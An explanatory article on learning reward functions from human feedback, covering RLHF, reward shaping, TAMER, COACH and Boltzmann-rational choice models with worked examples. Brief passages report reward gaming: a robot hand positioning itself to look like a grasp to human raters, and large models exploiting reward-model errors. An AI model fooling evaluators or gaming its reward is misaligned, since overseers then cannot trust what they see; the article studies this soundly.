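# Learning reward functions from human feedback alone: ratings, demonstrations, comparisons, interruptions and language

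## Learning what to optimise when no reward is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a game player, a language model) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Textbook tasks supply that reward, such as one point for a win at chess or the score in an Atari game. Reward learning is for tasks where nobody has written down a reward function, but people know roughly what they want. They can demonstrate it, describe it in words, judge the agent's behaviour or interrupt the agent. The system has to infer a reward function from this feedback and then optimise it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) credit RLHF with a decisive part in directing large language models towards human objectives.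 RLHF is also used in robotics, games and image generation.

### The task, and the part that goes missing

The standard model of a task that unfolds step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, a discount factor and a rule for where the agent starts. For a robot crossing a room, the state is its position, the actions are moves to neighbouring spots, and the transition probabilities give the chance that each move ends in each possible position, since the robot may slide on a slippery floor. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward is a number for each action in each state.

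A policy is the rule by which the robot picks its actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as one complete crossing; a piece of a trajectory is a segment. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives its return:

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$, and $H$ is the number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 5 that arrives two steps from now counts as 4.05, and with $\gamma=1$ timing makes no difference. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all random outcomes.

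Suppose the room now has a rug in it. The robot can drive over the rug in 4 steps, 2 of them on the rug, or go around it in 6. Each step gives a reward of −0.5, reaching the far side gives +5, and there is no discounting. It is unknown whether the owner minds wheels on the rug. Under hypothesis A, each step on the rug gives a further −1, and under hypothesis B it gives no further penalty.

| | Over the rug | Around the rug |
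|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Hypothesis B | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 |

The robot should go around if A is true and straight over if B is true. This example simplifies a grid world that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) used in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* to compare many kinds of human feedback.

Take the reward away, and researchers write what is left as MDP\R, with the backslash that mathematicians use for removing something from a set. The robot can still drive about, and with enough practice it can learn exactly where every move leads. No amount of driving will tell it whether the owner minds tracks on the rug. Only the owner's behaviour carries that information. (In the example just one number is missing, which keeps the arithmetic short. In a real task the price of time and the worth of the goal are usually unknown too.)

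An environment can reveal the goal even when the reward is hidden. If an episode ends whenever a simulated robot falls over, for example, the ending hints that falling matters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) noticed this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with the reward hidden. They removed such endings so that human feedback was the agent's only guidance about what to do.

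A robot that has learned the reward, and not just a route, can choose a new route when the layout changes. If somebody moves the sofa and the detour around the rug grows to 10 steps, the detour's return drops to 0, while driving over the rug still returns 1 under A. The best route has changed, although the reward has not. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a service robot that must do the same job in different layouts, and show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, an owner who prefers the 6-step detour has shown that the penalty for each rug step is more than 0.5, but the 10-step detour is worth taking only if that penalty is more than 1.5.

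### Why people do not just write the reward down

Writing the missing reward function by hand instead of inferring it is harder than it sounds, as research on self-driving cars shows. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the returns of two imaginary drives, one in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions give the drive that crashes the higher return.

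They then asked how much crashing each function would put up with before staying parked became the better choice. That means finding the success probability $p$ at which

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the return of each drive. None of the nine functions required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, and the strictest would approve a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which nobody should hold to road standards.

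Numbers like these are better explained by the difficulty of writing a driving reward than by carelessness. The reward has to cover progress, collisions, the law, fuel, the passengers' comfort and effects on everyone nearby, and combine them all into a single number. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at theirs described trial and error, in which they adjusted the function, trained, looked at the driving and adjusted again. Yet anyone can tell that the parked car is better than the crash. Reward learning starts from judgements like this, which people find easier than choosing the numbers.

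Language models can now draft reward functions as code. *RDA* (2026) reports that such methods match or surpass expert-designed rewards on standard locomotion and manipulation tasks. It repeats the common criticism that hand-made rewards are slow to build and brittle, and includes an example in which a humanoid robot with a human-designed reward reaches a box but never delivers it. Automating the coding reduces the labour, but these methods still need a source of judgement about what counts as success.

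### From feedback to a reward to a policy

A person could in principle act as the reward function and score every step. But deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so Christiano and colleagues ruled this out because it would take too much human time. Instead, they trained the agent in a repeating loop, using scores from a reward model that learns from the person. A reward model is a function, now usually a neural network, that predicts how good a state, action, trajectory or text is.

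1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and a sample of its behaviour goes to a person.
2. The person gives feedback, for instance by picking the better of two short clips.
3. Ordinary supervised learning adjusts the reward model until its scores account for the feedback collected so far.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise those scores, and the new behaviour supplies material for more feedback.

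In the rug example, the owner might watch both routes and choose the one that goes around the rug. That route earns 1 more than the other under A and 1 less under B, so the choice makes A more credible. How much more credible depends on how reliably people pick the better option, which has to be specified in a formula linking choices to rewards. A policy trained on A then goes around the rug.

Christiano and colleagues used the loop to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they had no reward function. The training took 900 comparisons, which the researchers supplied themselves in under an hour. In practice the steps run in parallel, so the agent keeps training without waiting for new comparisons. Its rewards change during training because each batch of feedback updates the reward model.

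Collecting feedback repeatedly during training matters. In one test on Pong, Christiano and colleagues collected all the feedback at the start, and the resulting agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which produced endless rallies. Human error cannot be the cause, because a program that knew the true score gave the feedback in place of a person. Early clips show only what an unskilled agent does, so a reward model fitted to them has little information once the agent improves and reaches situations that nobody has judged. The researchers therefore usually asked many questions early and kept asking at a falling rate. Some methods do not repeat the process. Demonstrations, for example, are often collected in one batch before training begins.

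The loop can only pass on what the person sees, however often it runs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from the same project in which people watched a robot hand from a single camera and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp. Adding visual depth cues solved that particular problem, but the case is a reason to treat feedback as imperfect evidence of what people want.

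### What the separate reward model buys

A policy can learn directly from feedback, without a reward model. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue for keeping the reward model because it separates what to achieve from how to achieve it.

Engineers can therefore test the reward before any agent trains on it. Comparing the crash with the parked car only requires adding up the rewards along two trajectories, and Knox and colleagues note that the same check works on a learned reward. If a trained agent later misbehaves, engineers can also ask whether the reward was wrong or the policy failed to maximise it. Robotics researchers now run such tests on a larger scale. *Robometer* (2026) measures how well a reward model trained on trajectory comparisons ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, and *RoboReward* (2026) offers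 a benchmark for models that score a robot's attempt from video once it ends.

A reward model also scores behaviour that nobody has labelled. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and the model supplied the reward for all of them. *CLIFT* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, reduces the need for human feedback further. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, proposes rewards for recorded attempts. The method keeps the proposals that agree with a small set of human preferences between pairs of attempts, then uses them to train one reward model for every task.

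An agent that infers a reward from demonstrations might also do better than its teacher. An agent that copies a clumsy driver drives clumsily, but one that has inferred the driver's destination might get there faster. The usual inference methods don't guarantee such improvement, because they look for a reward under which the demonstrations were nearly the best possible. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) starts from a ranked set of poor demonstrations and fits a reward that explains the ranking. On Atari games and simulated robots, agents trained on that reward often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. In the robot tests, the demonstrations came from half-trained agents and the ranking came from the true reward, so those results show what the method can do with a correct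 ranking. Human rankings will contain mistakes, though the paper reports that the method tolerates a good deal of noise in the ranking.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that a learner will outperform its teacher if three conditions hold: the learned reward is close enough to the true one, the teacher leaves enough room for improvement, and the trained policy comes close enough to the best behaviour. The second condition is hard to meet when the teacher is already almost perfect.

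Leike and colleagues base a larger ambition on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. When that is true, people can train agents to do things they could not do themselves, as with the backflip. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption sometimes fails. For example, checking a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, unless the agent must also explain it.

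### Five families of feedback

A feedback type is a kind of human signal that a system uses as evidence about the reward. The types fall into five broad families, and an owner who wants the robot off the rug could use any of them.

- Ratings: the owner watches the robot drive over the rug and gives it two stars out of five.
- Demonstrations: the owner takes the controls and steers the robot around.
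- Comparisons: the owner watches both routes and picks the one around the rug.
- Interruptions and corrections: the owner presses the stop button as the wheels reach the rug, or pushes the robot to one side.
- Language: the owner tells the robot to keep off the rug.

Each of these acts favours A over B but leaves gaps, several of which *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes. Ratings rank behaviour but discard how much better one crossing was than another. A demonstration constrains the reward mainly along the path the owner drove, so it may give the robot little information about other parts of the room. A comparison ranks two options without fixing the trade-offs beyond them. Pressing stop marks the behaviour as unacceptable but doesn't show the robot what it should have done instead.

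People also give feedback without meaning to. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who pushes a robot away, perhaps only to get past it, reveals something about the reward, because they could have left it alone.

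## How reward learning differs from reward shaping and from direct steering by a trainer

When the owner of the rug-crossing robot presses a button marked "good", the robot's software can use the press in several ways. It can add a point to a reward a programmer has already written. It can make the robot more likely to repeat what it just did, without using a reward function. Or it can treat the press as evidence about a reward that nobody has written down, which is reward learning. Researchers have built systems that do each of these, often under overlapping names, and the word "shaping" has two meanings.

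Three questions help distinguish the approaches. Does the agent still receive an environment reward, a score that the task or its programmer supplies without human judgement during training? How does the system interpret the human signal? Does training produce a reward function that a new agent could use, for instance after someone moves the sofa?

### Shaping a reward that already exists

Reward shaping, in the usual sense, begins with a task that has its own reward $R$. The designer adds a second signal $F$ to speed up learning, and the agent trains on $R+F$. An agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before finding it, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. But the agent now maximises the sum, and the best policy for the sum can be a terrible policy for $R$.

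Klassen (2016), in lecture slides, gives an example with a bicycle on a row of four positions and a goal just past the last one. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now has a reward of 2 and a move back still has a reward of −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. By repeating this forever, the bicycle can collect more reward than it would by going to the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which something similar happened. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for cycling away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

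Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, moving forward still earns an extra 3, but moving back now loses 3. One lap, a step forward and a step back, earns $(-1+3)+(-1-3)=-2$, the same as with no bonus. The bonuses and penalties cancel around any loop because the bicycle ends at the same potential where it started.

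The same cancelling happens along a whole trajectory. Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves only the two ends:

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}F(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})=\gamma^{H}\Phi(s_H)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonus adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return of every route from the same start, so the order of the returns stays the same.

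Klassen's slides also prove this for single decisions. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the action value: the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. Under potential-based shaping each action value becomes $Q^*(s,a)-\Phi(s)$. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so the best action in every state is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a converse too. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it, any other change can make the agent prefer a worse policy, unless the designer knows something more about the task. (The freedom to add potentials also makes learned rewards ambiguous, a problem that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) analyses.)

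Shaping is not guaranteed to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of a potential-based bonus depends on the agent's initial action values and the task's own rewards. Adding a constant to the potential can make the bonus more effective without changing the preferences the potential encodes.

Human praise need not follow the formula. An owner who says "good" whenever the robot rolls towards the far wall, but nothing when it rolls back, gives the +3 without the −3. A robot that maximises total praise could then do best by rolling back and forth.

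### Adding a person's approval to the score

In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) describe a video game in which 18 people taught a simulated cook called Sophie to bake a cake. Players could drag the mouse to send Sophie any number between −1 and 1 at any moment. Sophie also received an environment reward of −0.04 in every state short of the goal and −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. Sophie learned from both signals through a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A player's full-strength signal was 25 times as large as the step penalty, so players had a lot of influence over which behavior was rewarded.

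The algorithm treated each click as feedback on what Sophie had just done, but many players meant something else. Players could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and some did this to show Sophie what to pick up next. All but three players at some point rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions involves putting those back, so Thomaz and Breazeal concluded that these clicks had to be about future actions. In a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), they changed the simulated robot to accept guidance as well as feedback, and it learned significantly better on several measures with a second group of users.

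Sophie's designers decided in advance what a click meant, and they were partly wrong. Designers of systems with no environment reward can make the same mistake.

### TAMER: acting on predicted approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, let the trainer alone decide what the agent should do. They modeled the task as an MDP\R, a term from Abbeel and Ng's work on learning from demonstrations that means a Markov decision process without a reward function. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of action $a$ in state $s$.

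1. It reads any signal the trainer has sent since the last step. Silence changes nothing, since the trainer may have looked away or gone home.
2. If there is a signal, it compares the signal with the prediction and adjusts $\hat H$ to shrink the error. This is ordinary supervised learning.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent works out how its choice affects rewards many steps later. TAMER doesn't look ahead, because the trainer has already done so. A trainer who sees the robot turn towards the rug knows where that turn leads, and their disapproval takes the consequences into account. TAMER always picks the action it scores highest, but it still tries new actions because disapproval lowers the score of a bad action until another one overtakes it. Knox and Stone note that the agent would need some other form of exploration to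 find a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

People react late, which matters when the agent acts several times a second. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over recent steps according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. If $f$ is the probability density of the reaction delay, a step that ran from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds before the signal gets the credit

$$c_i=\int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

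For example, a car might act every 0.15 seconds while its trainer's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which is roughly the setup in one of the experiments. If the trainer's signal arrives at the end of a step, that step gets no credit because the trainer could not have reacted to it so quickly. The step before it gets 25 percent of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

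Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, where each move takes over a second, so delay in the trainer's feedback hardly matters. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. Of the other methods compared, the one that learned fastest was a reinforcement learning method that used the game's score. It cleared 5 lines per game at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Over a long run, TAMER did far worse than a genetic algorithm that learned nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared more than 586,000 lines per game.

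The other test was mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car rocks between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one of them. Agents trained by 19 people collected more reward over 20 attempts than either of two tuned reinforcement learning agents, though one of those caught up after about five attempts. Agents from the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that reinforcement learning agent. Trainers without a computer science background did as well as the others or slightly better, although there were only four of them. In both tests, Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for a high score and used the score to measure success, but the agents never received it.

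The original method used a linear model, which doesn't work on raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network and tested the new version on Atari Bowling. The agent could learn from little feedback because they first trained part of the network to compress game images, using footage of random play, and because they stored every feedback signal and reused it in training. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes and gave around 1,000 signals. On average the agents passed their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes, and six of the nine ended up bowling better than their trainers. Two deep reinforcement learning methods that relied on the game's score failed to learn a useful policy even with at least 50 million steps of training.

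Warnell and colleagues contrast Deep TAMER with the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues, which needed about 10 million simulated steps while the person was answering questions. Deep TAMER needed a few thousand, so it ran on an ordinary laptop and could in principle train a physical robot, but it required a person to watch and respond about once a second.

TAMER resembles reward learning in that it leaves a function behind, but $\hat H$ predicts approval, which already includes what the trainer expects to happen next. If the owner praised the robot for turning left because the short way round was on the left, that praise is misleading once the sofa blocks the way. A reward that penalizes each step on the rug would still be right. An agent that instead adds up $\hat H$ along a trajectory has a different problem, because it counts the same consequences repeatedly.

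### Putting the environment reward back

TAMER learned fast but stopped improving early, so Knox and Stone next tried using it as a head start for reinforcement learning. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), they took approval models from two of the earlier mountain-car trainers, one typical and the other the best of the 19, and combined each with the task's reward in eight ways. The learner was a standard algorithm that estimates action values.

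The most effective method added predicted approval to the action values only when choosing an action, leaving the reward unchanged, and reduced the weight on approval by 2 percent after each attempt. It produced the highest total reward over 500 attempts with both trainers' models. Adding approval to the reward, with the same fading weight, also outperformed the algorithm alone. Fading the weight matters because a permanent bonus could change which policy is best.

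One of the eight methods turned approval into a potential, with $\Phi(s)$ equal to the highest predicted approval available in state $s$. This method comes closest to having the guarantee from 1999, but it had the least effect of the eight. Knox and Stone suggest that approval carries information about which action is better in a given state, but very little about which states are better. A potential uses only information about states. They add that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which never used that information.

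Nearly every combination worked better when the learner began with low estimates of its action values. When the estimates start high, trying an action usually lowers its estimate. A learner that follows the trainer's advice therefore lowers its estimates of the good actions first, while the bad ones keep their inflated values. Müller and Kudenko later analyzed the same dependence on starting values in potential-based shaping.

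### Reading feedback as a label on the right action

If approval is mainly about which action to take, a system could use it that way and never convert it into a reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat each "right" or "wrong" as noisy evidence about whether an action is the best one available. Let $C$ be the probability that a label is correct, and let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels on an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. Then

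$$P(\text{action is optimal})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C=0.8$, each "right" multiplies the odds by 4, so two of them make the odds 16 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. With $C=0.5$, the labels are random, and the probability stays at 50 percent no matter how many the trainer gives. Another version of the formula covers several actions when only one is best.

This method keeps the environment reward. A reinforcement learner uses it to estimate how likely each action is to be best, and the system multiplies the learner's estimate by the one from the labels. Suppose the learner gives the route over the rug a 70 percent chance of being best and the detour 30 percent, and the owner has called the detour "right" twice. Multiplying and rescaling gives the detour about 87 percent. As the learner gains experience, its estimates become more extreme, and a handful of labels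 can no longer outweigh them.

Griffith and colleagues compared their method with reward shaping and with the two best techniques from Knox and Stone's 2010 experiments, on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They measured each method's gain over a learner without feedback as a share of the maximum possible reward. With a correct label after every move, their method scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger, compared with 0.58 and 0.16 for the best alternative. It also performed well when only 55 percent of labels were correct. When the labels were all correct but came after only one move in ten, it gained almost nothing.

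The setup of these comparisons gave the new method some advantage. A program with a list of the best moves replaced the human teacher, the new method had an estimate of how reliable the labels were, and the alternatives kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. An alternative still won one of the two tests with moderately good feedback. The experiments also left out the problem of delayed reactions, which TAMER's credit formula addresses.

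### Reading feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

TAMER and Policy Shaping both assume that a person's opinion of an action stays the same however well the agent is doing. Knox and Stone doubted this in 2009, and expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested the assumption with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

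Online participants trained the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked through the green squares, others a mediocre dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest clean route. In the third round, every dog took the mediocre detour. People rated the same first step on a scale from −50 to 50, and their ratings depended on what the dog had done before. The average rating was +9.8 among those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the mediocre dog, and −10.8 among those who had seen the good dog.

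MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people are reporting something close to the advantage of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from state $s$. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise while the agent nearly always picks the worst action, but its advantage drops to about −1 once the agent has learned to pick the best. Praise for the best action fades to zero as the agent adopts it, which is consistent with trainers who stop commenting on things that go well.

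Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the signal $f$ directly into the update of the policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_{\theta}\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If trainers really do report the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. They can do this only approximately, since they have to guess the agent's policy from watching it. COACH fits no model of the trainer's approval and leaves no reward function behind. Training produces a policy and nothing else.

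In a test on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that required combining earlier lessons, and it tended to forget what it had learned. In one case, the trainer gave TAMER a burst of rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, it correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer gave it a single reward for doing so. The earlier burst had led TAMER to predict a larger total, so the single reward lowered its estimate of the value of staying still. This can't happen with COACH, because any praise strengthens the action. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who used teaching techniques that suit COACH, so the test is weak evidence of how ordinary users would fare.

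### Where researchers draw the boundary

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, limit their work to rewards learned solely from human feedback, so they exclude TAMER and Deep TAMER, which they call interactive reward shaping. Knox and Stone wrote in 2009 that TAMER uses no environment reward and never combines one with the human signal, although the label suggests that it does. They used "shaping" in the animal trainers' sense of rewarding closer and closer approximations of a trick. Warnell and colleagues also list reward shaping as separate from their own line of research.

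Knox and Stone are right about the environment reward, but there is still a case for separating TAMER from reward learning because the two use the human signal differently. A TAMER agent predicts how its trainer would judge an action and acts on that prediction. A reward learner infers what the person values, then uses reinforcement learning to plan for the long term. TAMER therefore can't easily find a strategy that its trainer wouldn't recognise as good at the time.

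Kaufmann and colleagues draw the boundary more precisely in their survey, which focuses on methods that learn a reward model and train a policy on it, with human feedback as the only source of truth about the objective. This excludes reward shaping and any other human help with an already specified goal. People must also give feedback interactively while the agent learns, but the agent must not have to wait for it, so they need not be present all the time. TAMER takes its objective only from human feedback, but its trainer has to watch the agent as it learns. The survey mentions TAMER and COACH as early methods that learn directly from human rewards, then concentrates on less direct methods.

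Two of these criteria limit the scope more than they define reward learning. Requiring interaction excludes a reward inferred from one batch of demonstrations, even though that reward comes only from a person. Requiring a reward model excludes methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. These methods have attracted new interest, according to the survey.

### Language models with two kinds of reward

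Large language models now learn from environment rewards as well as human judgement. A program can check the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on code the model writes. Developers call the rewards from these checks verifiable rewards. People write the problems and tests, but nobody judges the model's answers during training, so a verifiable reward is an environment reward, like the score in an Atari game.

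The Chinese company DeepSeek described using both in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model R1. Rules calculated the reward for problems in mathematics, coding and logic. For open-ended requests, where no program can check the answer, it used reward models meant to capture human preferences. It avoided neural reward models for the reasoning problems because a model in large-scale training may learn to exploit their errors. DeepSeek also added a bonus for reasoning in a single language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. The bonus isn't potential-based, so the 1999 result gives reason to expect such a trade-off.

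A single training process can therefore include both reward learning and training that falls outside it. A request for a comforting letter falls under reward learning if the reward model is learned from people's preferences, while a request to solve an equation does not. When a developer adds a learned score to a verifiable one for the same answer, the situation resembles Sophie's kitchen, and the relative weight of the two scores helps determine which answer is best.

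| Approach | Does an environment reward remain? | What the system takes the human signal to be | Reusable reward function at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Yes | Advice about which states are promising, if a person supplies the potential | The task's own reward, unchanged |
| Approval added to the score (Thomaz and Breazeal) | Yes | Extra reward | No, only the task's own reward |
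| TAMER and Deep TAMER | No | A complete verdict on a recent action | A model of approval, tied to the situation the trainer saw |
| Policy Shaping | Yes | A noisy label on the best action | No, only the task's own reward |
| COACH | No | How much an action improves on current behaviour | No, only a policy |
| Verifiable rewards | Yes | No human signal during training | The checking program |
| Reward learning | No | Evidence about an unknown reward | Yes |

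## One model for all feedback: a choice among options

To use a button press as evidence about an unknown reward, a robot needs the probability that its owner would press the button under each possible reward, which statisticians call the likelihood. Jeon and colleagues propose one formula for the likelihood of every kind of feedback, even for acts as different as a push, a spoken instruction and a pick between two videos, which seem to need separate formulas. Their formula, called reward-rational choice, treats each piece of feedback as a choice among the things the person could have done, and assumes that people tend to choose what leads to a higher reward.

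### Options, groundings and the rationality coefficient

The choice set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the options the person chose from. In a comparison the options are explicit, because the owner sees both routes on a screen. More often they are implicit. An owner who drives the robot around the rug could have driven any other route, and one who presses the off switch could have let the robot continue.

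A reward function scores trajectories, but a sentence or a button press isn't a trajectory. The grounding $\psi$ therefore maps each option to the trajectories it stands for. Pressing the off switch stands for the route so far, followed by staying still until time runs out, while leaving it alone stands for the route the robot was going to take. An instruction such as "keep off the rug" fits many routes, so its grounding is a probability distribution over them, and the instruction's score is their average return.

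If the true reward function is $R$, the probability that the person chooses option $c$ is

$$P(c\mid R,\mathcal{C})=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c)}[R(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\psi(c')}[R(\tau)]\right)}$$

The numerator is the chosen option's weight, which grows exponentially with that option's expected return. The denominator is the sum of all the options' weights, so the probabilities sum to 1. Researchers call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational, because the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

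The rationality coefficient $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at negative values they tend to pick the worse option. If two options' returns differ by 1, they pick the better one 73 percent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 95 percent of the time at $\beta=3$. Only differences in return matter, so mistakes are common when the options are nearly equal and rare when one is much better.

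A value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, points out that choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards, so tripling every reward has the same effect as tripling $\beta$. Most methods use one fixed $\beta$ for all of a person's answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead proposes varying $\beta$ according to how reliable each answer is likely to be.

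### What one comparison reveals about the rug

The robot combines the likelihood with its prior, meaning what it believed before the feedback, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(R\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid R,\mathcal{C})\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'}P(c\mid R',\mathcal{C})\,P(R')}$$

Suppose the robot starts with equal credence in hypothesis A, that the owner minds wheels on the rug, and hypothesis B, that the owner doesn't. The owner watches both routes and picks the one around the rug. With $\beta=1$, the calculation goes as follows.

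1. Under A, the route around the rug returns 2 and the route over it returns 1. The probability of picking the detour is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)=7.39/(7.39+2.72)=0.73$.
2. Under B, the detour still returns 2 but the route over the rug returns 3. The probability of picking the detour is $e^2/(e^2+e^3)=7.39/(7.39+20.09)=0.27$.
3. Multiplying each by its prior of 0.5 gives 0.365 for A and 0.135 for B.
4. These add up to 0.5, so the new belief in A is $0.365/0.5=0.73$.

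With $\beta=3$, every return is multiplied by 3. The probability of picking the detour becomes $e^6/(e^6+e^3)=0.95$ under A and $e^6/(e^6+e^9)=0.05$ under B, and the belief in A rises to 0.95. The robot learned more from the same choice because it assumed a more reliable owner.

The final belief matches the likelihood under A only because the priors are equal and the two hypotheses favour opposite routes by the same amount. If the robot had started 80 percent sure of B, its belief in A would have risen from 0.20 to 0.40 with $\beta=1$, or to 0.83 with $\beta=3$.

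A real robot has to consider far more than two reward functions, often infinitely many, so it can seldom compute this sum exactly. Some methods approximate the sum, while others look for the single reward function that makes the feedback most probable instead of computing a full distribution. The second approach is the usual one when the reward model is a neural network.

The calculation gets simpler as $\beta$ becomes very large. The person then almost never picks anything but the best option, so each choice becomes a set of inequalities:

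$$R(\psi(c))\ge R(\psi(c'))\quad\text{for every } c'\in\mathcal{C}$$

In the rug example, picking the detour means that $2\ge 3-2p$, where $p$ is the penalty for each rug step. The robot therefore rules out every penalty below 0.5 and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

Jeon and colleagues use these inequalities to compare feedback types in their grid world, where the reward has separate weights for going on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the goal. A choice between two routes that both reach the goal gives no information about how much the goal is worth. A demonstration does give some, because the person could have driven somewhere else. But inequalities don't allow for mistakes. If an owner who minds the rug clicks on the wrong video, the true reward is permanently ruled out, whereas with $\beta=3$ the belief in A would fall to 0.05 and later answers could restore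 it.

### Where the exponential comes from

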